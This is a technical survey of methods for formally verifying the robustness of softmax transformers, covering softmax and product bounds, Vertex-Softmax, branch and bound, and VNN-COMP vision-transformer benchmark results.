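A proof about a model with sparsemax, ReLU, hard or linear attention does not apply to the softmax model which that model replaces. In the toy layer, for x between 0 and 0.5, the ReLU version never outputs more than 0.0625, while the softmax version reaches 0.281. A verifier can therefore prove "the output stays below 0.1" for the ReLU version, although this is false for the softmax version. Retraining also changes the weight matrices, so the two networks may differ in every layer.

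Somani acknowledges that the largest verified circuit, for closing quotation marks, covers only 1,280 fixed prompts and belongs to a modified model with program heads. In the small models, ordinary training after a program was installed restored the correct behaviour by routing the computation around the program. For the large model, Somani therefore trained only the parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off.

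A related approach verifies a program that imitates a transformer. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use examples to learn programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting tokens, and check them with existing software verifiers. On their benchmarks, learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds. The guarantee applies to the program, and it does not carry over to a transformer on other inputs just because the two agree on the training examples.

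For a finite list of inputs, one can run both models on every input and apply the replacement's verification result to the softmax model wherever the two agree. A perturbation box contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier needs a bound on the difference between the models, as in the equivalence proofs for pruned networks. Proving that bound requires bounds on the softmax model's attention, which the replacement was supposed to avoid. If the verified replacement is accurate enough, deploying it is usually simpler.

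## Bounding softmax attention without changing the model

To verify a trained softmax transformer without modifying it, a verifier has to bound every nonlinear step of attention above and below, using bounds simple enough to propagate through the rest of the network. Most progress since 2020 has come from tightening the bounds on the softmax and on the products before and after it.

Softmax bounds can be compared on a small example. Take one row of attention over three tokens with fixed values 0, 1 and 2, where each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The output is w_2 + 2w_3, and its exact minimum is 0.636. The crudest method bounds each weight separately. A weight is smallest when its own score is 0 and the other two are 1, which gives 1/(1 + 2e) = 0.155. Using this bound for both w_2 and w_3 shows that the output is at least 3/(1 + 2e) = 0.466.

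### Linear bounds on every step

Shi and colleagues bound the exponential, the sum and the reciprocal in turn, using the chords and tangents described earlier. For a score s between 0 and 1, the exponential lies below the chord 1 + 1.718s and above the tangent 0.824 + 1.649s. For three such scores, adding these bounds puts the sum of exponentials between 2.473 and 8.155, although its true minimum is 3. The lines bounding the reciprocal then have to cover a slightly wider range than necessary, and multiplying by the numerator adds the error of the McCormick planes. The errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's loosened bounds.

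The line below the exponential also has to stay positive, because otherwise the bounds would allow a sum of zero, and its reciprocal would have no upper bound. Shi and colleagues therefore keep the tangent point less than 1 above the lower end of the score range, for example by capping the distance at 0.99. The bounds become very loose when the score range is wide. For scores between 0 and 4, a tangent point at 0.99 gives a line that is only 0.027 at the lower end, where the exponential is 1. With three such tokens, the upper bound on the reciprocal is 12.4, while the true maximum is 0.333.

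Linear bound propagation usually works backwards from a neuron to the input, but in attention every position depends on every other, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues instead go forwards through the attention layers, writing the bounds in terms of the perturbed words, and backwards through everything else. On a small model of Yelp reviews, this method certified an average radius (Euclidean distance between word vectors) of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Going backwards everywhere certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and going forwards everywhere certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

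Plain intervals did far worse than the linear bounds. For the three-layer Yelp model, they certified an average radius of about 0.0000000007, compared with 0.072 for the linear bounds.

### Zonotopes and weights that sum to one

Wei and colleagues point out that the 2020 method does not use the fact that the weights in a row always sum to one. In the example, the first weight is at most 0.576 and the third is at least 0.155. When the first is at its maximum and the third at its minimum, the second must be 0.269, which raises the lower bound on the output from 0.466 to 0.579.

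*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that enforces this constraint. DeepT represents the possible values inside the network with zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared "noise symbols", each of which ranges from −1 to 1. If one score is 1 + 0.5e and another is 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the same noise symbol, their difference is exactly 0.5. Separate intervals for the two scores would allow any difference from −0.5 to 1.5. DeepT extends ordinary zonotopes, which suit box-shaped perturbations, to perturbations measured by Euclidean distance or by the sum of absolute changes.

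Nonlinear steps normally add new symbols to account for their errors, so the representation keeps growing. Liao and colleagues attribute DeepT's better speed and precision to the sum constraint and a technique for reducing the number of symbols.

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than those of the previous state of the art. They also certify long texts against an attacker who may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge that DeepT is much more efficient than backward propagation but does not certify more. The two groups probably compare DeepT with different baselines, since the 2020 work includes both the fast mixed procedure and the slow, fully backward one.

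### Curved bounds, linearized once

Wei and colleagues bound the whole softmax with a curved function instead of approximating each step linearly. If the verifier needs a linear bound, they then take a tangent plane to that function.

The first family of bounds keeps the exponential-reciprocal form. For a lower bound on w_i, it starts from 1/(1 + the sum of exp(s_j − s_i)) and replaces only the exponentials with chords, which gives a convex function of the scores. In the example, the smallest value of this function is 0.570. The weakness is that the chords overshoot the exponentials more, because a difference between two scores ranges from −1 to 1, twice the width of a single score's range.

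The second family comes from writing the softmax as exp(s_i − log-sum-exp(s)). One of its lower bounds leaves the numerator alone and puts chords over the single scores in the denominator:

w_i ≥ exp(s_i) / (3 + 1.718·(s_1 + s_2 + s_3)).

In the example, this guarantees an output of at least 0.635, almost the exact answer. But ordinary linear bound propagation can't carry a curved bound through later layers. Replacing the curve with its tangent plane at the centre of the score box lowers the guarantee to 0.580, or to 0.523 for the exponential-reciprocal family.

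Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. They prove the same for the lower bounds only with two inputs. With more inputs, the log-sum-exp lower bound is sometimes looser. They therefore offer another lower bound, which measures all scores relative to the token with the highest midpoint. It works better when one token dominates, because the exponentials then lie where the curve is nearly flat.

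Their attention experiments varied only the verifier's softmax bounds. Three small attention networks classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of the first 500 test images that each version of the verifier certified.

| Network (accuracy) | ε | Linear at each step | Exponential-reciprocal tangent | Log-sum-exp tangent | Relative log-sum-exp tangent |
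|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Large (99%) | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

None of the four bounds was best on every image. Across all nine combinations of network and ε, the relative log-sum-exp bound certified 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and at least one of the four bounds certified 2,628.

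The gains were far smaller on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. For a transformer with 74% accuracy, all versions certified 68.8% of the reviews at a perturbation of 0.02, and the largest improvement at 0.16 was from 26.4% to 28.2%.

In one common situation, newer work on attention replaces all of these softmax bounds with an exact calculation. This applies when the verifier has only a separate range for each score and must bound a known weighted sum of the attention weights. The curved bounds are still useful where a convex solver needs a constraint on the softmax itself, as in the ensemble problems discussed earlier.

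### Solving the softmax step exactly

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, start from the fact that a verifier rarely needs the whole softmax. When it works backwards from a classification margin to a row of attention, it needs a lower bound on a single number,

c·softmax(s) = c_1·w_1 + … + c_K·w_K,

over a score box, where each s_j lies between l_j and u_j. The fixed coefficients c_j combine the tokens' values with the effect of the later layers on the margin. Earlier methods relaxed the softmax without looking at c. Vertex-Softmax minimizes this number directly.

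Write y_j for exp(s_j). If every score except s_i is fixed, the objective has the form

(c_i·y_i + A) / (y_i + D),

where D is the sum of the other exponentials and A is their sum weighted by the coefficients. Its derivative with respect to y_i is (c_i·D − A)/(y_i + D)². The numerator doesn't contain y_i, so the objective only rises, only falls or stays constant as s_i moves through its range. One can therefore push s_i to one end of the range without increasing the objective. Doing this for each score in turn leads from any minimum to a corner of the box that is just as low.

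A box with K scores has 2^K corners, too many to check for a long row, but sorting the coefficients leaves only K + 1 to check. As the previous section showed, raising a score pulls the output towards that token's value, and here the coefficients take the place of the values. Let ρ be the smallest possible output. At the minimum, every token with a coefficient below ρ must have its highest score, because raising it pulls the output down, and every token with a coefficient above ρ must have its lowest. Tokens with a coefficient equal to ρ make no difference. With the coefficients in ascending order, the minimum is therefore at a corner where the first m tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Checking every m from 0 to K finds this corner without knowing ρ in advance.

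For c = (0, 1, 2) and scores between 0 and 1, there are four candidates instead of eight corners:

| Scores set to 1 | Weighted sum of exponentials | Sum of exponentials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| First | 3 | e + 2 = 4.718 | 0.636 |
| First two | e + 2 = 4.718 | 2e + 1 = 6.437 | 0.733 |
| All | 3e | 3e | 1 |

The full algorithm is short:

1. Sort the tokens by coefficient, from lowest to highest.
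2. Subtract the largest upper score bound from all the score bounds, which leaves the result unchanged and prevents overflow, and exponentiate them.
3. Compute running sums of the upper exponentials from the front of the list and of the lower exponentials from the back, both with and without the coefficients.
4. For each m from 0 to K, add the matching front and back sums, divide, and keep the smallest result.

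The running time grows as K log K because of the sort. For 16 tokens, checking all 65,536 corners took 0.114 seconds, while the algorithm took 0.0004 seconds. For 128 tokens, the algorithm took less than 0.005 seconds. To find the largest output instead of the smallest, the verifier negates the coefficients, runs the same algorithm and negates the result, which gives 1.364 in the example.

All the guarantees for the example can now stand side by side:

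| Method | Output is at least |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds at each step, in Wei and colleagues' restatement | 0.340 |
| Separate weight intervals | 0.466 |
| Tangent to the exponential-reciprocal bound | 0.523 |
| Weight intervals that must sum to one | 0.579 |
| Tangent to the log-sum-exp bound | 0.580 |
| Log-sum-exp bound, kept curved | 0.635 |
| Vertex-Softmax | 0.636 |

The stepwise linear bounds do worse here than plain intervals, but they are still useful in a real network because they express the attention weights in terms of the scores. This preserves some of the dependence on the input that intervals lose.

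### What no score box can tell

Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest lower bound that a sound method can compute from c and the separate score ranges alone. Those ranges define a box, and a sound bound must hold at every point in it, including the corner that attains the minimum.

Part of that information is how the scores vary together. In the example, the minimum occurs when the first score is high and the second and third are low. If the first two scores were always equal, this combination could not occur and the true minimum would be 0.733, but the box would be the same.

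The verifier also loses the dependence between a token's score and its value. Suppose one token's score and value both equal x, where x is between −1 and 1, and the only other token has score and value 0. The output is x·sigmoid(x), which never falls below −0.269. A verifier that lets the score and value vary separately can guarantee only a lower bound of −0.731, because it pairs the value at x = −1 with the weight at x = 1.

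A third loss arises because Vertex-Softmax minimizes each row separately and adds up the results, even though the worst input for one row may not be the worst for another. Splitting the input box into smaller ones reduces all three losses but creates many more cases to check.

### From one row to a verified image classifier

Vertex-CROWN implements the algorithm in a working verifier. It uses CROWN, the linear bound propagation method underlying α,β-CROWN, to compute the score ranges and lower bounds on the coefficients. Attention weights are never negative, so replacing a coefficient with a lower bound cannot raise the result, and the final bound stays sound. Vertex-CROWN then solves each row exactly and adds up the minima.

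Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi first tested it on small MNIST classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. They cut each image into 16 or 49 patches and turned each patch into a token. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly.

| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
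| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

For the 16-token networks, the figures are averages over three training runs, with up to 1,000 images per run for the two-digit task and 500 for the ten-digit task. The jump from 20.3% to 77.8% is large, but it comes from telling 0 from 1, which is about the easiest task in image classification. With all ten digits, almost every image at the same ε remains unproved. A proof for ten classes has to establish nine margins, and it fails if the bound on any one of them is too loose.

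Later layers shrink the gains further. In a full transformer block, a small feed-forward network follows attention and must also be bounded. For such blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both the ordinary CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound on each margin and keep the higher one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0% for a network with a clean accuracy of 70.8%. At ε = 0.03, it rose from zero to 5.8%. On grey-scale CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.6% for a network with a clean accuracy of only 34.6%.

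On an MNIST block, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. The combined method spent about 90% of its time bounding the scores, values and later layers, and 0.02% on Vertex-Softmax.

On synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens, Vertex-Softmax gave tighter bounds on average than Wei and colleagues' log-sum-exp bounds at every length, and was 3 to 24 times faster. With four tokens, it certified 18.0% of the cases, compared with 12.8% for the log-sum-exp bounds. With 32 or more tokens, neither method certified any cases. Vertex-Softmax also beat a reimplementation of a 2024 linear softmax relaxation on problems with up to 16 tokens.

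Stronger general-purpose methods are a harder test. The comparison included branch and bound and α-CROWN, which is CROWN with tuned slopes. On small attention blocks, the certified percentages were:

| Block | ε | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| 6 tokens, width 16 | 0.03 | 58.3 | – | 59.1 |
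| Several heads, with residual connection | 0.03 | 41.0 | – | 33.7 |
| Several heads, with residual connection | 0.05 | 6.7 | – | 16.3 |

Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds with a ten-minute limit. The first two rows cover only 24 cases each. In both rows, every case that branch and bound failed to certify ended with no answer or an error, so more time might have changed branch and bound's score. The fourth row shows that a method with an exact softmax step can do worse than one that relaxes the softmax but tunes the whole network's bounds together.

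All these certificates are computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but the proofs assume real numbers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a version with conservative rounding that makes the certificate of the softmax step rigorous. In their Fashion-MNIST check at ε = 0.02, every certified margin was above 0.0001, so rounding probably didn't change any of those results.

### Choosing between the planes around a product

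Vertex-Softmax takes the score ranges as given, and those ranges depend on how tightly the verifier bounds the products of queries and keys. There are two McCormick planes for the lower bound and two for the upper. The 2020 method always uses the same one of each pair, and Liu and colleagues built BuFFeT to combine both.

Call the two upper planes U and V. The tightest upper bound at each point is whichever is lower, and a ReLU can express that choice:

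min(U, V) = U − ReLU(U − V).

The verifier can then replace ReLU(t) by its usual linear lower bound αt, for any α from 0 to 1. This gives

(1 − α)·U + α·V,

a single plane that is a valid upper bound for every α. Setting α = 0 recovers the 2020 choice. Lower planes work the same way.

In the earlier example, with q between 1 and 3 and k between 0 and 2, averaging the upper planes 2q + k − 2 and 3k gives q + 2k − 1. This plane overestimates qk by 2 at two corners, while each original plane overestimates it by 4 at one corner. All three overestimate it by 1 at the centre.

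Huang and colleagues, who proposed the same mixtures in their own paper, observe that the average error over the rectangle is the same for every α. Mixing still helps because a proof depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest, and changing α moves the error to a different part of the rectangle. Nobody knows that input beforehand, so both groups use gradient descent to adjust the mixtures until the lower bound on the margin becomes positive.

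BuFFeT has a faster version, r-BuFFeT, which picks one of the two planes by a rule instead of optimizing α. It computes the range of U − V and chooses V if the range reaches further above zero than below. But with the formula as the paper prints it, the range is always symmetric, so the rule always ends in a tie. In the example, U − V = 2q − 2k − 2 runs from −4 to 4, and in general it runs from minus the rectangle's area to plus the area. The differences Liu and colleagues measured must therefore come from something else in the implementation, such as how it handles ties or the use of tighter ranges than the formula gives.

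The optimizing version, o-BuFFeT, does not have this problem. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of the language model BERT. They trained one model of each kind on SST and another on Yelp, then ran 140 tasks on each of the ten models. In every task, the attacker perturbs one word vector, and the verifier looks for the largest perturbation it can certify.

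With one layer, the new bounds hardly differed from the 2020 ones. With six layers, the largest improvements were a factor of 1.8 for r-BuFFeT and 3.6 for o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest was about 2.7. In one of the 1,400 tasks, o-BuFFeT did worse than the 2020 method, because the search over α can get stuck. The average time for a six-layer SST model also rose from 11 seconds to 974 with o-BuFFeT, compared with 13 for r-BuFFeT.

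Huang and colleagues' averages show more modest gains from tuning the planes. On three-layer models, their mixtures raised the average certified Euclidean radius by 9% on Yelp, from 0.1300 to 0.1415, and by 3% on SST, from 0.2706 to 0.2786. A single check of a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds instead of 21. They also tried tangents to a curved bound on the product, much as Wei and colleagues had done for the softmax. That version helped less, and on a one-layer SST model it did worse than the original planes.

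### Softmax or products?

Only one experiment compares the two improvements directly. Liu and colleagues took the three-layer SST model, fixed the size of the perturbation and measured how much each method raised the lower bound on the margin:

| Change to the 2020 method | Average improvement in the margin bound |
|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp softmax bounds | 1.18% |
| Tuned planes for the products | 0.46% |
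| Both | 1.61% |

The softmax bounds helped more than twice as much, and the combined gain is nearly the sum of the two separate gains, as one would expect if they remove different errors, but both gains are tiny. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether most of the slack in this model lies elsewhere or the perturbation was so small that the original bound was already close to the true margin.

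The image experiments give stronger evidence that the softmax bounds matter. When Wei and colleagues changed only those bounds, certification of their large MNIST network at ε = 4/256 rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. The gains of Vertex-CROWN over ordinary CROWN are even larger but harder to attribute, because they combine a better softmax step with a different treatment of the products of weights and values. Ordinary CROWN puts planes around these products, while Vertex-CROWN avoids the planes by replacing the values with fixed lower bounds.

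Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also measured the gap that remains when the softmax step is exact, using problems small enough to search with a fine grid. For a single row of attention, the bound was 0.205 below the smallest output found, with 0.157 of that gap due to bounding the values separately and 0.048 due to the score box. They conclude that the values and the later layers are the main remaining sources of slack. Their two-row example doesn't quite fit that conclusion, since 0.228 of its total gap of 0.379 came from the score box and the other 0.151 came from minimizing the rows separately.

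On this evidence, the old linear softmax bounds were the largest avoidable error in small image models with wide score ranges. An exact softmax step removes that error with little extra computation. The remaining error comes mostly from the products and from the dependencies lost when quantities are given separate ranges. In text models with several layers, neither error clearly dominates, although tuning the bounds on the products seems to help more as depth increases. None of these papers combines Vertex-Softmax with tuned planes, and the Vertex-Softmax experiments use only a single transformer block, so its value in a deep transformer is unknown.

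## Branch and bound on softmax transformers, and the competition results

When the bounds from the previous section are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can turn to branch and bound. Most verifiers with this ability were built to split ReLUs, and no split makes an exponential or a product linear. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended the search to these functions anyway. Their method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN. (Zhouxing Shi, the first author, also led the 2020 work on verifying transformers.)

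### What a split does inside attention

GenBaB can split the range of any number that feeds a nonlinear step. If a score lies between 0 and 4, for example, one case might cover scores from 0 to 2.6 and the other scores from 2.6 to 4. The straight lines around the exponential then fit more closely in each case. An attention head offers these candidates:

| Quantity to split | Steps with tighter bounds |
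|---|---|
| Query entry | Its products with the matching entry of every key |
| Key entry | Its products with the matching entry of every query |
| Score | Its exponential |
| Sum of exponentials in a row | Every division in that row |
| Attention weight | Its products with all entries of one value vector |
| Value entry | Its products with that token's weight in every row |

Branch and bound can also split the inputs of the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Some splits help in many places at once. With 16 tokens, for example, splitting a key entry tightens the bounds on 16 products, while splitting a score tightens the bounds on only one exponential.

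In the earlier example with q between 1 and 3 and k between 0 and 2, splitting q at 2 halves the largest error of each McCormick plane, from 4 to 2. Splitting k as well halves it again, but the verifier then has four cases to check.

### Choosing the splitting point

A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, zero. For other functions, Shi, Jin and colleagues measure how loose a pair of bounding lines is by the area between them, and look for the point that makes the total area over both halves as small as possible. Take the exponential from 0 to 4, with a chord above it and the tangent at the midpoint below:

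| Split | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6 |
| At 2, the middle | 24.8 |
| At 2.6 | 18.9 |

Ignoring the requirement that the lower line stay positive, the best split point for the exponential lies to the right of the middle, because the curve bends more sharply on that side. For a single product, splitting in the middle is always best, because the volume between one lower and one upper McCormick plane is half the square of the rectangle's area, and two equal halves minimize the total. If a quantity feeds several nonlinear steps, GenBaB adds up their areas or volumes.

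Solving this problem at every split would slow the search, so GenBaB solves it beforehand for ranges between −5 and 5 and stores the best split points in a table. During the search, it looks up the nearest entry, or splits in the middle if the table has no valid entry. This preparation took 746 seconds for a vision transformer (ViT) and is needed only once per network.

### Choosing which quantity to split

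Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it with a shortcut:

1. In the first run, before any splitting, it stores linear bounds on every candidate in terms of the network's input.
2. For each possible split, it recomputes the bounding lines only for the nonlinear steps directly after the candidate. It reuses the stored bounds for the later layers, which gives a linear bound on the margin in terms of the candidate.
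3. It replaces the candidate with its stored linear bounds. This jumps straight to the input, skipping the layers in between, and the result is an estimate of the new margin bound.

The verifier then splits the candidate with the most promising estimate. An older heuristic stops just before the candidate and ignores the remaining linear terms. In a comparison by Shi, Jin and colleagues on a small feedforward network with sine activations, a generalized version of that heuristic proved 9 of 100 instances (each instance is one image with its property). The shortcut raised this to 56, and the tabulated splitting points raised it to 60. These results do not show how much either idea helps in a transformer.

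### Recomputing the bounds

After a split, GenBaB updates the range of the split quantity in each resulting case. It adds the split as a constraint with multipliers, as β-CROWN does for ReLUs, and recomputes the lower bound on the margin. It discards cases with a positive bound and returns the others to the pool for further splitting, until the pool is empty or time runs out. It processes many cases in parallel on a GPU.

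To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of other quantities after a split. Inside attention, splitting a query entry tightens its products with the keys, but the linear bounds on the next exponential still cover the old range of the score. To tighten those bounds too, the verifier has to split the score itself.

### In what sense the search is complete

Shi, Jin and colleagues do not state a completeness theorem. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks. Their tool description appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

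For softmax, enough splitting can still prove a property that holds with some margin. Suppose the margin is at least 0.1 for every input in the box. As the ranges shrink, the total error that the bounding lines introduce into the margin eventually falls below 0.1, and every remaining case then either passes or contains no actual input. This argument assumes that the search eventually splits every range that matters, tunes the multipliers well enough and makes no rounding errors. If the property is false, the attack that runs alongside the search has to find a counterexample, and a gradient attack can miss one.

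We can claim little more for branch and bound on softmax transformers than completeness up to a margin, given unlimited time, and the time is the problem. A transformer with two layers, three heads and four tokens has 96 attention scores. Halving each score's range once would produce 2^96 cases, before splitting any query, key or value. In practice, the method works only when a few well-chosen splits are enough.

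### Results on small vision transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues adversarially trained four ViTs on CIFAR-10, using images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, while keeping them inside the perturbation box. In both training and verification, each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

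They removed images that plain CROWN could already verify and images for which PGD found a counterexample, and kept at most 100 of the rest per model. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

| Model | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
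| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

The counts without splitting are low partly because the selection removed the images that a simple bound could prove. GenBaB proved 242 of the 300 instances, compared with 22 without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs proved 235, so almost all of the improvement on these transformers came from the feed-forward layers. Splitting inside attention as well added seven proofs.

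In a second test, which comes closer to isolating attention, Shi, Jin and colleagues ran GenBaB on the three MNIST networks of Wei and colleagues. Each network has a single self-attention layer, and the test used 500 images with ε = 0.02.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Not refuted by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
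| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

Splitting closed most of the gap between the number of images verified and the upper bound from the attack on the medium network, but 250 images remained undecided on the large one. On the large network, the curved softmax bounds did better than α,β-CROWN without splitting, so they would be worth trying inside the search. GenBaB should allow this, since it does not depend on a particular set of bounds.

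The runs without splitting were a reasonably strong baseline because they already tuned the mixture of the two McCormick planes for each product, as BuFFeT did two years later. On very small models, however, an exact softmax step can help more than a long search. In the Vertex-Softmax tests, branch and bound took minutes per case and certified fewer cases than the exact step did.

### The competition's ViT benchmark

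The α,β-CROWN team also proposed a ViT benchmark for VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition. It dates from 2023 and contains two CIFAR-10 classifiers, which Ladner and colleagues describe as follows:

| | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Size of each patch | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| ε in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
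| Weight of the interval loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The team trained both networks mainly with PGD. For the three-layer one, it added a small penalty computed from interval bounds, which pushes the network towards weights that are easier to verify. It also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of a batch of images during training, but both are fixed afterwards, so the verifier handles an affine step instead of a division that depends on the input.

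Each network comes with 100 randomly chosen images, a perturbation of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The team first removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images for which PGD, run for 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, found a counterexample. The remaining images are hard to attack and to prove robust.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. By the teams' own lists, eight of them entered this benchmark, and six solved at least one instance:

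| Tool | Proved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 77 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 89 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 130 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 137 |
| n2v | 20 | 180 |

"Not solved" includes timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown", which all score zero. The other two entrants, NNV and SuperSimple, do not appear in the results for this benchmark. SuperSimple is a minimal baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting. Agate, Bright, CORA, nnenum and SobolBox did not list the benchmark.

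α,β-CROWN proved many instances in under four seconds, and others took between 20 and 60. Its overall win in 2026 followed others in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Vibecheck, in second place overall, is a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

### Why ACT's perfect score needs checking

ACT comes from the University of New South Wales and finished tenth overall. On the ViT benchmark, it typically returned "proved" after about one second, even for images that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. But on a benchmark of larger ReLU networks for CIFAR-100, ACT solved 49 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 160. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the regular track for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

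Its ViT proofs may still be correct. All 200 properties may well be true, since an intensive attack failed to refute them. But the benchmark could hardly expose a wrong proof, because a proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. No tool found one for any of the 200 instances, so a program that printed "proved" without reading the network would have earned the same score.

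The scoring rules are meant to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing "proved" raises the expected score only if the chance of a penalty is below one in 16. That chance is close to zero on a benchmark whose designers have already removed every image that a strong attack could break. The α,β-CROWN team warns that, for this reason, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

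The competition's separate SoundnessBench test contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it in 2026. ACT did not enter it, and the SoundnessBench networks have no attention layers. The team behind both benchmarks refers readers to earlier work that planted hidden counterexamples in ViTs. Running ACT on such models would be a good check, and until someone does, 123 of 200 is the safer figure for the state of the art.

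ACT's result also lowers the other tools' scores, because the competition scores each tool relative to the best one on each benchmark. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points for the ViTs instead of 100. Removing ACT's ViT result would not change the overall ranking.

### Rounding and the counterexample rules

Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the property by up to 0.000001. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, and they contradicted other tools' proofs. Penalized answers therefore rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

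Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. They replayed every counterexample on a CPU with fixed versions of the software and compared it with the original specification:

| Result of the replay | Points for the finder | Overturns another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Input allowed, output violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
| Input allowed, output misses by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
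| Input not allowed, or output misses by more | −150 | no |

Suppose a verifier reports a counterexample because its GPU computes a margin of −0.00002, but the replay gives +0.00003. The verifier still gets its points, and so does a tool that reported a proof. Only one of them can be right about the network as a function on the real numbers, but the competition does not determine which.

The input must lie within its bounds, with no numerical tolerance. An attack often pushes pixels to the edge of the perturbation box, and rounding can then put a value just outside it. A tool can avoid this by moving the input slightly inwards and running the network again before it reports a counterexample.

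Proofs undergo no comparable check. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, but many verifiers compute their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on a GPU. Rounding errors could produce a certified margin of 0.0000001, though they are very unlikely to produce one of 0.5. The organizers want to require proofs that a separate program can check, but call this a longer-term goal.

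### How small these transformers are

The two benchmark networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The same competition includes VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and no attention, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The tasks are not equally hard, because some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow changes to only a few pixels. Still, the result shows that parameter count alone does not determine what a verifier can handle.

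The number of uncertain inputs matters at least as much. Another competition benchmark consists of networks that generate and then assess images, and some of these networks contain vision transformers. The benchmark's networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of its 21 instances. A verifier can cut the input box into small pieces when there are five inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

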